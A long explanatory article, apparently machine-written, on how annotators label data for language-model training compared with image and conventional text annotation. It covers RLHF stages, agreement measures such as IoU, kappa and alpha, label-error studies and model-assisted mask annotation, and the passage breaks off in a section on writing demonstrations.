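# How training data for large language models is labelled, compared with image and conventional text annotation

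## What is data annotation, and where do human labels enter the training of a language model?

Data annotation, also called labelling, is the work of adding judgements to data so that a machine-learning model can learn from them or a developer can test a model against them. People usually make these judgements, though models now make many of them too. The people are called annotators, and the written instructions they follow are called guidelines. For years, annotators worked mostly on photographs, video and short texts. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, they also judge text that a model has just written and write text for a model to imitate.

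### Three items and their labels

A camera behind a car's windscreen photographs a cyclist half hidden by a parked van. An annotator opens the photograph in an annotation platform (the software that shows the items and stores the results), drags a rectangle around the cyclist and picks a class from a list. The resulting record is small. *JRDB* (2019), a dataset of pedestrians seen from a robot, stores the position of the box's upper left corner, the box's width and height, and a few other details, such as how much of the person is visible on a four-level scale. An object detector trained on many thousands of such annotated photographs learns to draw boxes and assign classes in unannotated ones.

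Where the box should go depends on the guidelines. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, collected boxes for more than 238,200 people in street images from 12 European countries. Annotators had to draw a tight box around the full extent of each person or rider, estimating any part hidden from view, and tag each rider with the type of vehicle. In *D²-City* (2019), a collection of dashcam video, a cyclist gets one box for the bicycle and another for the rider, who is labelled a "person", and a shared group number links the two. Both approaches are sensible, but a detector trained on one will put its boxes in the wrong place by the standard of the other.

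Now a sentence: "Northfield Software opened an office in Lyon." The annotator highlights the company's name and chooses "organisation", then highlights the city and chooses "location". The platform turns the highlights into one tag per word:

| Northfield | Software | opened | an | office | in | Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ORG | I-ORG | O | O | O | O | B-LOC |

In named entity recognition, the tag B marks the first word of a name, I marks a word that continues it, and O marks a word outside any name. A model trained on sentences tagged this way learns to predict the tags for new ones, and can then find company names in news reports.

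Labelling names in text is nearly mechanical for people's names, but other names are harder. *Universal NER v2* (Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of annotated names in 22 languages that uses only three types: person, location and organisation. Its example of a hard case is "the White House", which is an organisation when it announces a policy and a location when it hosts a meeting. On the Korean documents that more than one annotator labelled, agreement was 0.945 for people and 0.443 for organisations, where 1 is perfect. Annotators also disagree about where a name begins and ends. *YoNER* (2026), a dataset of names in Yorùbá, reports much lower agreement on whole names than on whether a single word belongs to a name.

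The last item shows the annotator a question to a chatbot, "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?", and two answers. Answer A is short and recommends blotting, cold water and a little wool detergent. Answer B is longer and friendlier, but recommends a hot wash with bleach, which would ruin the jumper. The annotator picks A, and the platform stores the question, both answers and the choice as a preference comparison. Training on many of these comparisons adjusts a reward model, which gives any answer a score, until the answers annotators preferred tend to score higher than the ones they passed over.

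This label records only which answer the annotator preferred, whereas the box and the tags describe something in the item. Someone who reads the file later cannot tell whether the annotator rejected B for the bleach or for its length, or whether the choice was close. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, pairwise comparisons are simple, but their main issue is that they may hide how strongly the annotator preferred one answer. Scores from 1 to 7 would show the strength, but annotators use the scale differently, so one person's 5 is another's 6.

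### What people supply at each stage of training

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which developers feed it a very large body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and it learns to predict each token from the ones before it. No annotator takes part, because the correct answer to every prediction is already in the text, and this makes it possible to train on so much of it. OpenAI reports in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model's training data includes more than 10 trillion tokens of text, most of it presumably used for pretraining. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, compares a pretrained model to a sophisticated autocomplete in its notice on model training. The model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it continues text, and it may not answer a question helpfully because questions in its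 training text are not always followed by helpful answers.

Annotators enter the process after pretraining, in the stages developers call post-training. The clearest example is still InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, because its developers published the counts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test and started from GPT-3, a pretrained model. They then followed three steps.

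In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, annotators wrote demonstrations, each pairing a prompt with the kind of answer the model should give, and the team trained the model to reproduce those answers. Next, the tuned model produced several answers to the same prompt, annotators ranked them from best to worst, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to favour higher-scoring answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

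| Stage | What people supply | Prompts used for InstructGPT | What the stage produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text they wrote for other purposes | None | A model that continues text |
| Instruction tuning | Demonstrations | About 13,000 | A model that answers instructions |
| Reward model | Rankings of model answers | 33,000 | A model that scores answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts only, without labels | 31,000 | A model whose answers score higher |

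Despite its name, the "reinforcement learning from human feedback" step in the bottom row used no new human labels. The annotators' judgements reached the language model only through the reward model, along with any errors the reward model had made in learning them.

The amount of human-labelled data is tiny compared with pretraining data, but its effect was large. Annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues note that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of their annotators and researchers rather than to any broader notion of human values.

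Demonstrations are useful even though comparisons can also steer the model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that reinforcement learning reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot reinforce one it never makes. If the model only rambles about jumpers and never answers the wine question, there is no good answer for the reward model to score highly. Demonstrations help the model produce some good answers, which the later stage can then select.

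Developers have changed the recipe since 2022 in ways that affect who annotates what, and they seldom run it just once. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, production teams keep updating the comparisons, the reward models and the test prompts, so annotation is ongoing. This is partly because, unlike the photographs used to train an image detector, the answers that annotators compare come from the model in training. They change as the model improves, and a better model makes new kinds of mistakes.

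Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), drop the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). The annotator's task stays the same, so *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a philosophical analysis of what annotators' judgements are for, extends almost all of its argument to DPO.

Training changes more for tasks whose outcome a program can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip preference training for these tasks and go directly from an instruction-tuned model to reinforcement learning, using the result of the check as the reward. People then contribute earlier, by devising the tasks and the checks. When a program can't check the outcome, a rubric (a list of separately checkable criteria for grading an answer) can serve a similar purpose.

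The number of training examples has grown, and models generate much of the increase. *From Tokens To Agents* contrasts InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 demonstrations with modern systems, which often train on millions of examples, some human-written and some synthetic. OpenAI reports that it used its own earlier models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, to generate training data for GPT-6 Astra, and worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real-world knowledge work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave, as jobs for the workers it engages through outside platforms.

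Nobody outside the large developers can say how much of each they use. Anthropic told researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) that its human-made data comes from internal teams and a variety of outside vendors, and that further details are proprietary. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* also gives the company no credit for disclosing the instructions it gives those people. Any account of current practice at the large developers therefore rests partly on older papers and open projects.

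### Labels that train and labels that test

Developers can use an annotator's judgement to train a model, or hold it back to test a model that has never seen it. The annotator may not notice any difference. Braun and colleagues split their street images into 60% for training, 10% for validation (choosing settings during development) and 30% for the final test, and labelled all three sets with the same kinds of boxes. Of the eleven datasets that Blevins and colleagues added to their collection, five exist only as test data.

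Test data has to be kept strictly separate from training data, since a model can do well on items it has seen by remembering them. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by customer, so no customer had prompts in both sets.

For boxes and names, annotators make the test labels once. Developers treat these labels as correct (calling them gold labels) and automatically compare every later model's output with them. This works less well for chatbot answers, because each new model writes new answers that somebody has to judge. In the InstructGPT project, annotators supplied the training data and then rated the finished model's answers to test prompts, so they may have been grading a model that had learned their personal taste. The team checked this with a separate group of annotators who had produced no training data, and that group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The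 experiment was preliminary, but the result makes it less plausible that the original annotators preferred InstructGPT simply because it had learned their taste.

Labelling errors also have different effects in training and test data. One wrong box among thousands in the training data may have little effect, as long as the errors are not all biased in the same direction. A wrong gold label in a test set lowers the score of every model that gets the item right. If 5% of the gold labels are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes scores 95%, and a model that reproduces the annotators' errors can score higher.

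### Measuring agreement on shapes

There is rarely an answer key to check gold labels against, so the usual substitute is to have two or more annotators label the same items independently and measure how much they agree. Blevins and colleagues generally ask for at least two annotators on at least 5% of the data, and report that even this small overlap can expose misunderstood guidelines or an incompetent annotator. Low agreement is a reliable sign that the annotators, the guidelines or the item itself needs attention, but high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are correct, because two people can make the same mistake.

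Two people who draw a box around the same cyclist will almost never choose identical pixels, so agreement on shapes is measured by how much they overlap. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that both boxes cover divided by the area that at least one of them covers. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

Suppose one annotator draws a box 80 pixels wide and 160 high, and a colleague draws a box of the same size 10 pixels further to the right. Each box covers 80 × 160 = 12,800 pixels. The boxes overlap in a strip 70 pixels wide, which covers 70 × 160 = 11,200 pixels. Together they cover 12,800 + 12,800 − 11,200 = 14,400 pixels, so the IoU is 11,200 / 14,400, or about 0.78.

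The same 10-pixel error lowers the IoU far more for a distant cyclist whose box is only 20 pixels wide and 40 high. The shared area is then 400 pixels, the combined area is 1,200, and the IoU drops to 0.33. Requiring the same IoU for all objects therefore means annotators must draw boxes much more precisely around small ones.

IoU also doesn't distinguish carelessness from a difference in guidelines. If one annotator boxes the bicycle with its rider (80 by 160) and another boxes only the bicycle, which fills the lower half (80 by 80), the IoU is 6,400 / 12,800 = 0.5, though both may have followed their own guidelines perfectly. IoU works for any outline, including masks, where annotators mark an object pixel by pixel. It can also be used to compare an annotator's outline with a gold label, or a detector's output with either.

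### Measuring agreement on categories

For categories, the natural start is to count how often two annotators chose the same label. The trouble is that they will sometimes coincide by luck, and how often depends on how common each label is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For each label, the share of items that one annotator gave that label is multiplied by the share that the other annotator gave it. The chance agreement is the sum of these products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa can also be negative.

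Two hypothetical annotators sort 200 online comments into "abusive" and "acceptable" and agree on 170 of them (85%). In one batch, each annotator uses both labels equally often. In another, each calls 90% of the comments acceptable.

| | Even batch | Lopsided batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose "abusive" | 85 | 5 |
| Both chose "acceptable" | 85 | 165 |
| They disagreed | 30 | 30 |
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
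| Chance agreement | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70 | 0.03 / 0.18 ≈ 0.17 |

The lopsided batch's low score is justified. Each annotator flagged 20 comments as abusive, but only five comments were flagged by both. These labels are close to useless for training an abuse filter, and the raw agreement of 85% does not show this.

The correction for chance agreement is usually milder with preference comparisons. If the platform shuffles which answer appears on the left, "left" and "right" each win about half the time, so chance agreement is near 0.5 and kappa is roughly twice the raw agreement, minus one.

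Kappa values from different projects are hard to compare because kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. Some statisticians also question kappa's correction for chance agreement, since annotators who are unsure do not guess at random. On a popular scale, anything from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement, but the cut-offs were proposed without evidence. It makes sense to read kappa alongside the raw agreement and the label counts.

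Cohen's kappa also requires exactly two annotators who have both labelled every item. In large projects, dozens of people usually each label part of the data, and those parts overlap unevenly. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of annotators and works when some labels are missing. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can also treat a 5 against a 6 on a rating scale as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 7.

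These measures are little help with a demonstration. Two annotators may each write a good answer to the wine question with hardly a sentence in common, and neither overlapping areas nor matching categories will show that both did well. Anyone organising such work therefore needs to work out how the requirements of annotation for language models differ from those for images and conventional text, in what people produce, how others check it and who can do it. They also need to work out whether a common set of tools, workflows and staff can meet the requirements of all three.

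## How are images and text labelled for conventional tasks?

In computer vision and conventional language tasks, annotators mostly add labels to existing material, such as a class or outline for a photograph or a link between words in a sentence. This lets developers split the work into small steps, give the same item to several people and, more recently, use models for many of the steps. The best-known datasets still contain a surprising number of errors.

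### Labels for images, video and 3D scenes

| Label | What the annotator does | What the file stores | Typical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Picks a category for the whole image | A category name | Several objects in one image |
| Box | Drags a rectangle around an object | Four numbers and a class | Hidden parts |
| Polygon | Clicks points along the outline | A list of corner positions | Curves and holes |
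| Pixel mask | Marks every pixel of the object | A yes or no for each pixel | Hair, fences, blurred edges |
| Video track | Follows one object from frame to frame | A box or mask per frame, with a shared identity number | Objects that vanish and return |
| 3D box | Fits a box around an object in a 3D scan | Centre, length, width, height and heading | Sides the scanner cannot see |

A more detailed label takes longer to make but can serve more purposes. Software can turn a mask into a box by finding the smallest rectangle around it, but a box does not record the object's outline. Timings in *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) imply that drawing a box takes about 7 seconds if the annotator clicks the object's outermost points, while a mask in COCO, a widely used dataset of everyday photographs, takes about 90 seconds.

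Masks also come in two kinds. In a photograph of five parked cars, semantic segmentation gives all the car pixels the same label, while instance segmentation gives each car its own mask, which a model needs if it has to count the cars.

For video, annotators often draw the object in a few key frames and let software fill in the positions between them. They still have to recognise an object that disappears behind a bus and reappears, so that they can give it the same identity number. 3D boxes are common in data for self-driving cars, where a laser scanner (lidar) records the surroundings as a cloud of points. The laser hits only the near side of a parked car, so the annotator has to estimate where the far side ends.

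### Finding, outlining and checking

Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, split image labelling into separate tasks. Annotators identified which of 91 object types appeared in a photograph, marked each individual object, and traced the outlines. The team collected 2.5 million labelled objects in 328,000 images this way. Splitting the work keeps each question short, and a person looking for cups is less likely to overlook one than a person busy tracing a chair.

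A different group of annotators then checked the COCO masks, but many flaws remained. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024) lists coarse boundaries, apples and doughnuts without masks, and single masks that cover several bananas. When one object partly hides another, some masks continue across the object in front and others stop at its edge. The paper suggests that some annotators did not think a mask around a group had a wrong outline. If so, the checkers may have correctly answered the question they were given and still let the error through.

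Penquitt, Klees and colleagues re-annotated COCO and three other well-known datasets using a more thorough version of this sequence (*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, 2026). Annotators put a point on every object that might belong to a given class. The team repeated this step three times, each time showing the existing points and asking for any that were missing, because an object without a point would never reach the later steps. Two annotators then worked on the box for each point, and at least eleven chose the object's class. Finally, experts removed duplicates.

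| Dataset | Objects labelled originally | After re-annotation | Clearly missing boxes, as a share of original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (streets) | 62,649 | 65,856 | 3.6% |
| KITTI (streets) | 39,597 | 63,348 | 2.4% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 31,561 | 34,262 | 2.4% |
| COCO (validation images only) | 36,781 | 51,487 | 7.3% |

The 60% increase for KITTI is not an error rate, because its original annotators left some regions unlabelled on purpose and many of the added objects are tiny. The last column counts only objects that are at least 40 pixels high and whose class annotators largely agreed on (a probability of at least 0.8). By that standard, KITTI is missing few boxes, while 9.5% of COCO's boxes were badly placed and only 0.3% had the wrong class. Annotators seldom give an object the wrong class in these datasets, and more often miss it or draw its box carelessly.

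In the class step, the platform showed annotators the class that the point was supposed to mark, which could bias their answers. Penquitt and colleagues collected some labels without this suggestion and found that annotators had tended to confirm the suggested class for Pascal VOC and for kitchen objects in COCO. The effect was weak or absent for KITTI, presumably because cars and pedestrians are easier to tell apart. They corrected for the bias statistically. The same bias is a risk whenever a platform fills in a label for the annotator to approve.

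### ImageNet and the errors in test sets

ImageNet labels whole images by class, rather than outlining objects as COCO does. Its most widely used version, ImageNet-1k, has 1,000 classes and exactly one label per image. That label usually came from the search query that retrieved the image, and online workers with minimal training helped build the dataset. The 50,000 validation images, commonly used as a test set, are still the standard measure of progress in image recognition.

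In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. They trained models to flag doubtful labels. For most of the datasets, they then showed each flagged item to five people hired online, and counted the label as an error if fewer than three thought it applied. The estimated error rates averaged at least 3.3%, and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% for QuickDraw (quick sketches). For ImageNet they found 2,916 errors, an error rate of about 6%.

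That figure was a minimum, since people checked only the 5,440 ImageNet images that the models had flagged. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues asked trained annotators to check all 50,000 images and found about 12% of the labels wrong. Another 3.8% of the images contained nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. In one typical error, a photograph of a suspension bridge was labelled "pier". A much harder case was a sidewinder labelled as a Saharan horned viper, which the team identified only after tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah.

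Correcting the labels raised some models' scores more than others. General-purpose models that accept images, such as GPT-5.4, gained 5 to 6 percentage points, whereas models trained in the usual way on labelled images gained at most 1.2. Part of the gain comes from more lenient scoring, because the new labels allow several right answers per image. But that applies to every model, so the difference suggests that the old labels favoured models that had learned patterns peculiar to ImageNet's labels.

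### From drawing masks to checking them

Masks are slow to draw and scarce on the internet, so drawing them was an obvious task to automate. Over three projects, Meta's Segment Anything teams moved annotators from drawing masks to correcting a model's masks, and then used models to do much of the checking.

| Project and phase | Work left to people | Amount collected | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
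| SAM, stage 1 | Click on objects and correct the model's masks | 4.3 million masks | 34 seconds a mask, falling to 14 |
| SAM, stage 2 | Add the objects the model missed | 5.9 million masks | 34 seconds a mask |
| SAM, stage 3 | None | 1.1 billion masks | None |
| SAM 2, phase 1 | Outline the object in every frame with SAM's help | 16,000 tracks | 37.8 seconds a frame |
| SAM 2, phase 2 | Outline it once and redo frames where tracking fails | 63,500 tracks | 7.4 seconds a frame |
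| SAM 2, phase 3 | Correct the track with occasional clicks | 197,000 tracks | 4.5 seconds a frame |
| SAM 3, phase 1 | Check and correct everything | 4.3 million image–phrase pairs | About 50 seconds a pair, in a later test |
| SAM 3, phase 2 | Correct masks and share the checking with models | 122 million pairs | Not given |
| SAM 3, phase 3 | Correct masks, with models doing most of the checking | 19.5 million pairs | About 23 seconds a pair, in the same test |
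| SAM 3, phase 4 | Check and correct video tracks | 134,000 video–phrase pairs | Not given |

In the original Segment Anything project, professional annotators clicked on an object, the model (SAM) immediately drew a mask, and the annotators corrected it with more clicks or a digital brush. The team retrained SAM on the new masks six times during the first stage, and annotators had less to fix as the model improved. The time per mask rose again in the second stage because SAM had already masked the easy objects, leaving annotators with the harder ones.

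In the third stage, the team placed a 32 by 32 grid of points over each image, and SAM generated masks for whatever lay under each point. Software kept the masks with high confidence scores and removed duplicates, leaving about 100 per image. As a quality check, professional annotators corrected all the masks in 500 images. In 94% of cases, the automatic and corrected masks had an intersection over union above 0.9, while earlier studies found 0.85 to 0.91 between two human annotators. The comparison slightly favours the model, since the annotators started from its masks and may have left small faults uncorrected. The masks had no class labels because the team never asked annotators to name what they outlined.

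Video takes longer to label than a single image because objects must be outlined across many frames. At 6 frames a second, a 14-second clip has 84 frames, so outlining one object at 37.8 seconds a frame takes about 53 minutes. Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues (2024), in *SAM 2*, cut this to 4.5 seconds a frame, or just over six minutes, by building a model that carries a mask forward from frame to frame and remembers earlier corrections. By the last phase, annotators edited only 19% of the frames. Of the faster masks, 89% had an overlap above 0.75 with the frame-by-frame ones, but for small objects the figure was 73%. The team kept the frame-by-frame method for its validation and test videos to avoid testing SAM 2 on outlines it had helped to draw.

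A separate group of annotators judged each finished track. They sent poor ones back for correction and rejected any that followed something without a clear boundary. They also judged tracks that SAM 2 had generated automatically, and the acceptable ones went straight into the dataset. About 452,000 of the 643,000 tracks in the published dataset were automatic.

SAM 3 also has to know what things are. Given a short phrase such as "striped cat", it should outline every striped cat in the image, and nothing if there isn't one. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, had one model propose phrases and another propose masks, and divided the rest of the work into three tasks:

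- In mask verification, the checker accepts or rejects each proposed mask, depending on its quality and whether it fits the phrase.
- In exhaustivity verification, the checker looks at the accepted masks and decides whether any matching object is still without one.
- In correction, a person adds, removes or redraws masks wherever the exhaustivity check failed.

In phase 1, people did all three tasks. The team then used their decisions to train versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 model, called AI verifiers, to take over the two checking tasks. To compare the verifiers fairly with people, the team set aside one human answer per item and scored both it and the AI's answer against the majority of the remaining human answers. On mask verification, the AI verifier matched the majority 77.7% of the time and the human 75%. On exhaustivity, the two were almost level, at 81.1% and 81.8%. Human checkers therefore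 disagreed with the majority on a quarter of the masks, although they had only five answers to choose from.

AI verifiers roughly doubled the output per hour of human work when Carion and colleagues timed annotation of food and drink, a subject on which they had trained neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers. Annotators worked on pairs of an image and a phrase, and the time saved depended on whether the image contained what the phrase named. When the object was absent, the average human time per pair fell from 30 seconds to 6. When it was present, the time fell only from 207 seconds to 152, because people still had to correct the masks. Pairs without the object make up 88.5% of SAM 3's main dataset and teach the model when to outline nothing. With the verifiers in place, the team labelled another 39 million images with no human work.

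### Classes, spans, relations and written pairs

Conventional language tasks have a similar range of labels. The simplest is a class for a whole text, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Other labels mark a span of words within the text, such as a name.

A relation connects two spans and usually has a direction. In "Northfield Software opened an office in Lyon", the annotator might draw an arrow labelled "has office in" from the company to the city. If someone has marked only "Northfield" as the company's name, the arrow will start from an incomplete span. Relations are also easy to miss. A paragraph with ten names has 90 ordered pairs, and annotators mark only the few that are related. As with unlabelled objects in photographs, the file does not show whether the annotator overlooked a relation or there was none to mark.

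For some tasks, annotators write text themselves. They translate a sentence, or read a passage and write a question that it answers. In natural language inference, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, they may receive "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and write one sentence that must be true and another that cannot be. Other annotators can check the result by labelling each pair of sentences without seeing the writer's intended label. The check is then a classification task, so agreement is easy to measure.

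### Drafting, testing and revising the guidelines

Project teams usually write guidelines for any of these labels by trial and error. A team drafts definitions and examples, then has several annotators label the same small batch independently. It measures their agreement, for instance with kappa, and looks at which labels they confused. If most disagreements over hotel reviews are between "neutral" and "mixed", the team can define the two more clearly or merge them. It then tests the revised guidelines on new items, since annotators already know the answers to the old ones. Once agreement is good enough, the main annotation begins, and the team adjudicates the disagreements that remain.

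In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) followed this cycle to label how research papers described their human annotation. Twelve annotators, from master's students to professors, held pilot rounds and long discussions to settle 26 categories, such as how each paper's annotators were recruited and what they were paid. They generally chose answers from closed lists, because free text would have been harder to compare. Two people then labelled each paper independently and discussed their disagreements, and a third decided any that remained.

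Before discussion, the pairs gave the same answer 79.2% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.585. Alpha was above 0.8 for facts that papers state outright, such as pay, and lower for matters that annotators had to infer, such as expertise. The team had dropped 20 of its 61 papers because annotators found them too complex or could not agree on how many annotation tasks they contained, so agreement would probably have been lower on a typical set of papers. Measuring agreement before adjudication makes sense because answers are no longer independent once annotators have discussed them.

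Guidelines may still need revising after the main annotation begins. Volkov and colleagues could not write reliable guidelines in advance, although they had expected earlier studies of ImageNet's problems to make this possible. They first asked annotators to label every visible object from the 1,000 classes. Some annotators zoomed in and found objects only a few dozen pixels across, so the labels depended on how hard each person had looked. The team then changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out on first viewing. Later, annotators asked whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face, and the team added tags for imitations and reflections. Each change left earlier labels out of date, so annotators had to recheck images they had already finished.

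### Combining several people's labels

Adjudicating every item is expensive, so large projects often collect several labels per item and combine them automatically. The simplest method is a majority vote. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a vote among three is right about 90% of the time and a vote among five about 94%.

But annotators' mistakes are often not independent. If most annotators take a sidewinder for a horned viper, adding annotators only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier research in which a single expert label was better than the average of ten labels from online workers on fine distinctions like this.

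A majority vote also gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene proposed a remedy in 1979, which estimates the correct labels and each annotator's error rates together, without needing any gold labels:

1. For each item, use the shares of the vote as a first guess at the probability of each class. If two of three annotators chose "abusive", the probability of "abusive" starts at 0.67.
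2. Treat these probabilities as if they were correct, and estimate how common each class is. For each annotator, also estimate how often they give each label to items of each true class.
3. Recalculate every item's probabilities from these estimates. For each class, multiply how common it is by each annotator's rate of giving the label they gave when that class is the true one. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
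4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 can overturn a majority. Suppose the model has estimated that 20% of comments are abusive, and has these estimates for three annotators:

| Annotator | Flags abusive comments | Flags acceptable comments | Label for this comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | Abusive |
| B | 40% | 2% | Acceptable |
| C | 40% | 2% | Acceptable |

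The product is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.065 for "abusive" and 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.038 for "acceptable". The probability that the comment is abusive is therefore 0.065 / (0.065 + 0.038), or about 63%, even though two of the three annotators, B and C, labelled it "acceptable". Their labels are weak evidence that it is acceptable because they miss most abuse.

The method estimates each annotator's reliability from their pattern of agreement with the others over many items, so it needs enough labels from each person. Its most important assumption is that every item has one true class. It also assumes that all items of a class are equally hard and that, given the true class, annotators make their mistakes independently. If B and C share a misunderstanding of the guidelines, their agreement may lead the model to overestimate their accuracy.

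### What researchers report about their annotators

To judge a dataset, a reader needs to know who labelled it and how. Kunilovskaya and colleagues labelled a small set of papers by hand, then used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract the same information from 1,603 papers published at major language-technology venues between 2018 and 2025. These papers described 2,667 separate annotation tasks.

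| Detail | Share of tasks for which the paper reported it |
|---|---|
| How the team recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotator training | 18.7% |

Readers can therefore usually find out where the annotators came from, but not what instructions they followed or whether anyone trained them. Some teams may have trained their annotators without mentioning it. Papers across the field may report these details even less often, because the researchers found most of their papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation", which favours papers that emphasise their annotation.

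The model's extraction seems good enough for such totals. It matched the adjudicated gold labels 79.9% of the time, with an alpha of 0.606, slightly above the agreement between two people. That comparison favours the model, because adjudication had removed some human mistakes from the gold labels. It matched individual annotators' original answers 74.8% of the time, with an alpha of 0.602. However, the gold set covers only 72 tasks, and the model's error rate of one in five makes the result for any single paper unreliable.

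Reporting improved between 2018 and 2025, but more slowly after 2022, when the main conferences introduced a checklist on responsible research. Throughout this period, papers that used people to evaluate a model's output gave fewer details than papers that built a dataset. This gap matters more now that such evaluations have become much more common.

### One correct answer, and where it fails

Image and text annotation have developed similarly because their tasks have much in common. Except for written pairs, the item exists before the annotator sees it and stays the same however many people label it. Teams mostly fix the set of labels in advance, even if they revise it later. Teams in both fields also usually assume that each item has a correct label, so a majority vote or a senior reviewer can settle a disagreement.

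That last assumption was failing before anyone compared chatbot answers. Northcutt and colleagues' annotators rejected 2,916 ImageNet labels, but a majority agreed on the proposed replacement for only 1,428 of them. For most of the others, they thought that both labels applied or that neither did, or they reached no majority. Agreement was lower for film reviews labelled as positive or negative, where a majority chose the opposite label for only 173 of 725 rejected labels. Volkov and colleagues later found that a third of ImageNet's validation images should have more than one label, so in many cases the original dataset had recorded one right answer and left out the rest.

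Hate speech labels also depend on who the annotators are. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite studies in which annotators' backgrounds influenced what they found offensive, and their social and political attitudes influenced what they labelled as sexist. A majority vote on such items partly reflects whom the project recruited. Yet papers on these subjects did not systematically describe their annotators better than papers on other subjects.

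Some vision researchers no longer reduce annotators' answers to a single label. Penquitt and colleagues record the share of votes for each class as a "soft label". If 8 of 11 annotators call an object a bicycle and 3 call it a motorcycle, its label is 73% bicycle and 27% motorcycle. For part of SAM 3's test data, Carion and colleagues had three people annotate each phrase separately, because it can be unclear whether a phrase like "mirror" includes the frame. They scored the model against the annotation that best matched its output.

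## How are example instructions and answers written?

Making a demonstration for instruction tuning is closer to writing than to labelling, because the annotator writes an answer that becomes the training material, rather than, for example, drawing a box around a cyclist in an existing photograph. The model will imitate the answer's tone, length and any mistakes. Agreement scores are little help with such answers, so teams put their effort into choosing and instructing writers and reading what they write.

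### What the model learns to copy

Call the prompt x and the answer y, made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T. The model assigns a probability to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Adding up the logarithms gives the log-probability of the whole answer:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Training adjusts the model to raise this sum across all the demonstrations. The sum usually excludes the prompt's own tokens. When training the chat model Llama 2, Meta's developers joined each prompt to its answer with a marker in between and set the loss (the quantity that training reduces) to zero on the prompt, so the model learned only from producing the answers, according to *Llama 2* (2023).

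The model is trained to predict every token of the answer, regardless of how much each one contributes. If most answers open with "Great question!", the model learns to open that way too. A different but equally good answer earns no credit, because training scores the model only on how well it predicts the annotator's words.

Training also pushes the model to reproduce mistakes in the answers. Suppose an annotator writes that water boils at 90 °C at sea level, and the model assigns "90" a probability of 0.01 and "100" a probability of 0.9. The loss on that token is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, whereas it would have been about 0.1 if the annotator had written "100". Less likely tokens produce larger corrections, so this error changes the model more than the correct answer would have. As with misplaced boxes in image annotation, an error repeated across many answers does more harm than an isolated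 one.

A model that predicts the annotators' words better does not necessarily write better answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's predictions of unseen demonstrations stopped improving after one pass through the data, but further passes improved people's ratings of its answers, so they trained it for 16 passes. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, saw a similar pattern in a model they trained on only 1,000 demonstrations. They chose the final version by hand, using 50 prompts they had set aside.

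### Choosing the tasks and finding prompts

A team has to decide what mix of tasks to train the model on. Contractors sorted prompts from OpenAI's customers by type of task. Of these prompts, 45.6% were requests for a piece of text such as a story or an advertisement, 12.4% were open questions, 11.2% were requests for ideas and only 3.5% were classification tasks.

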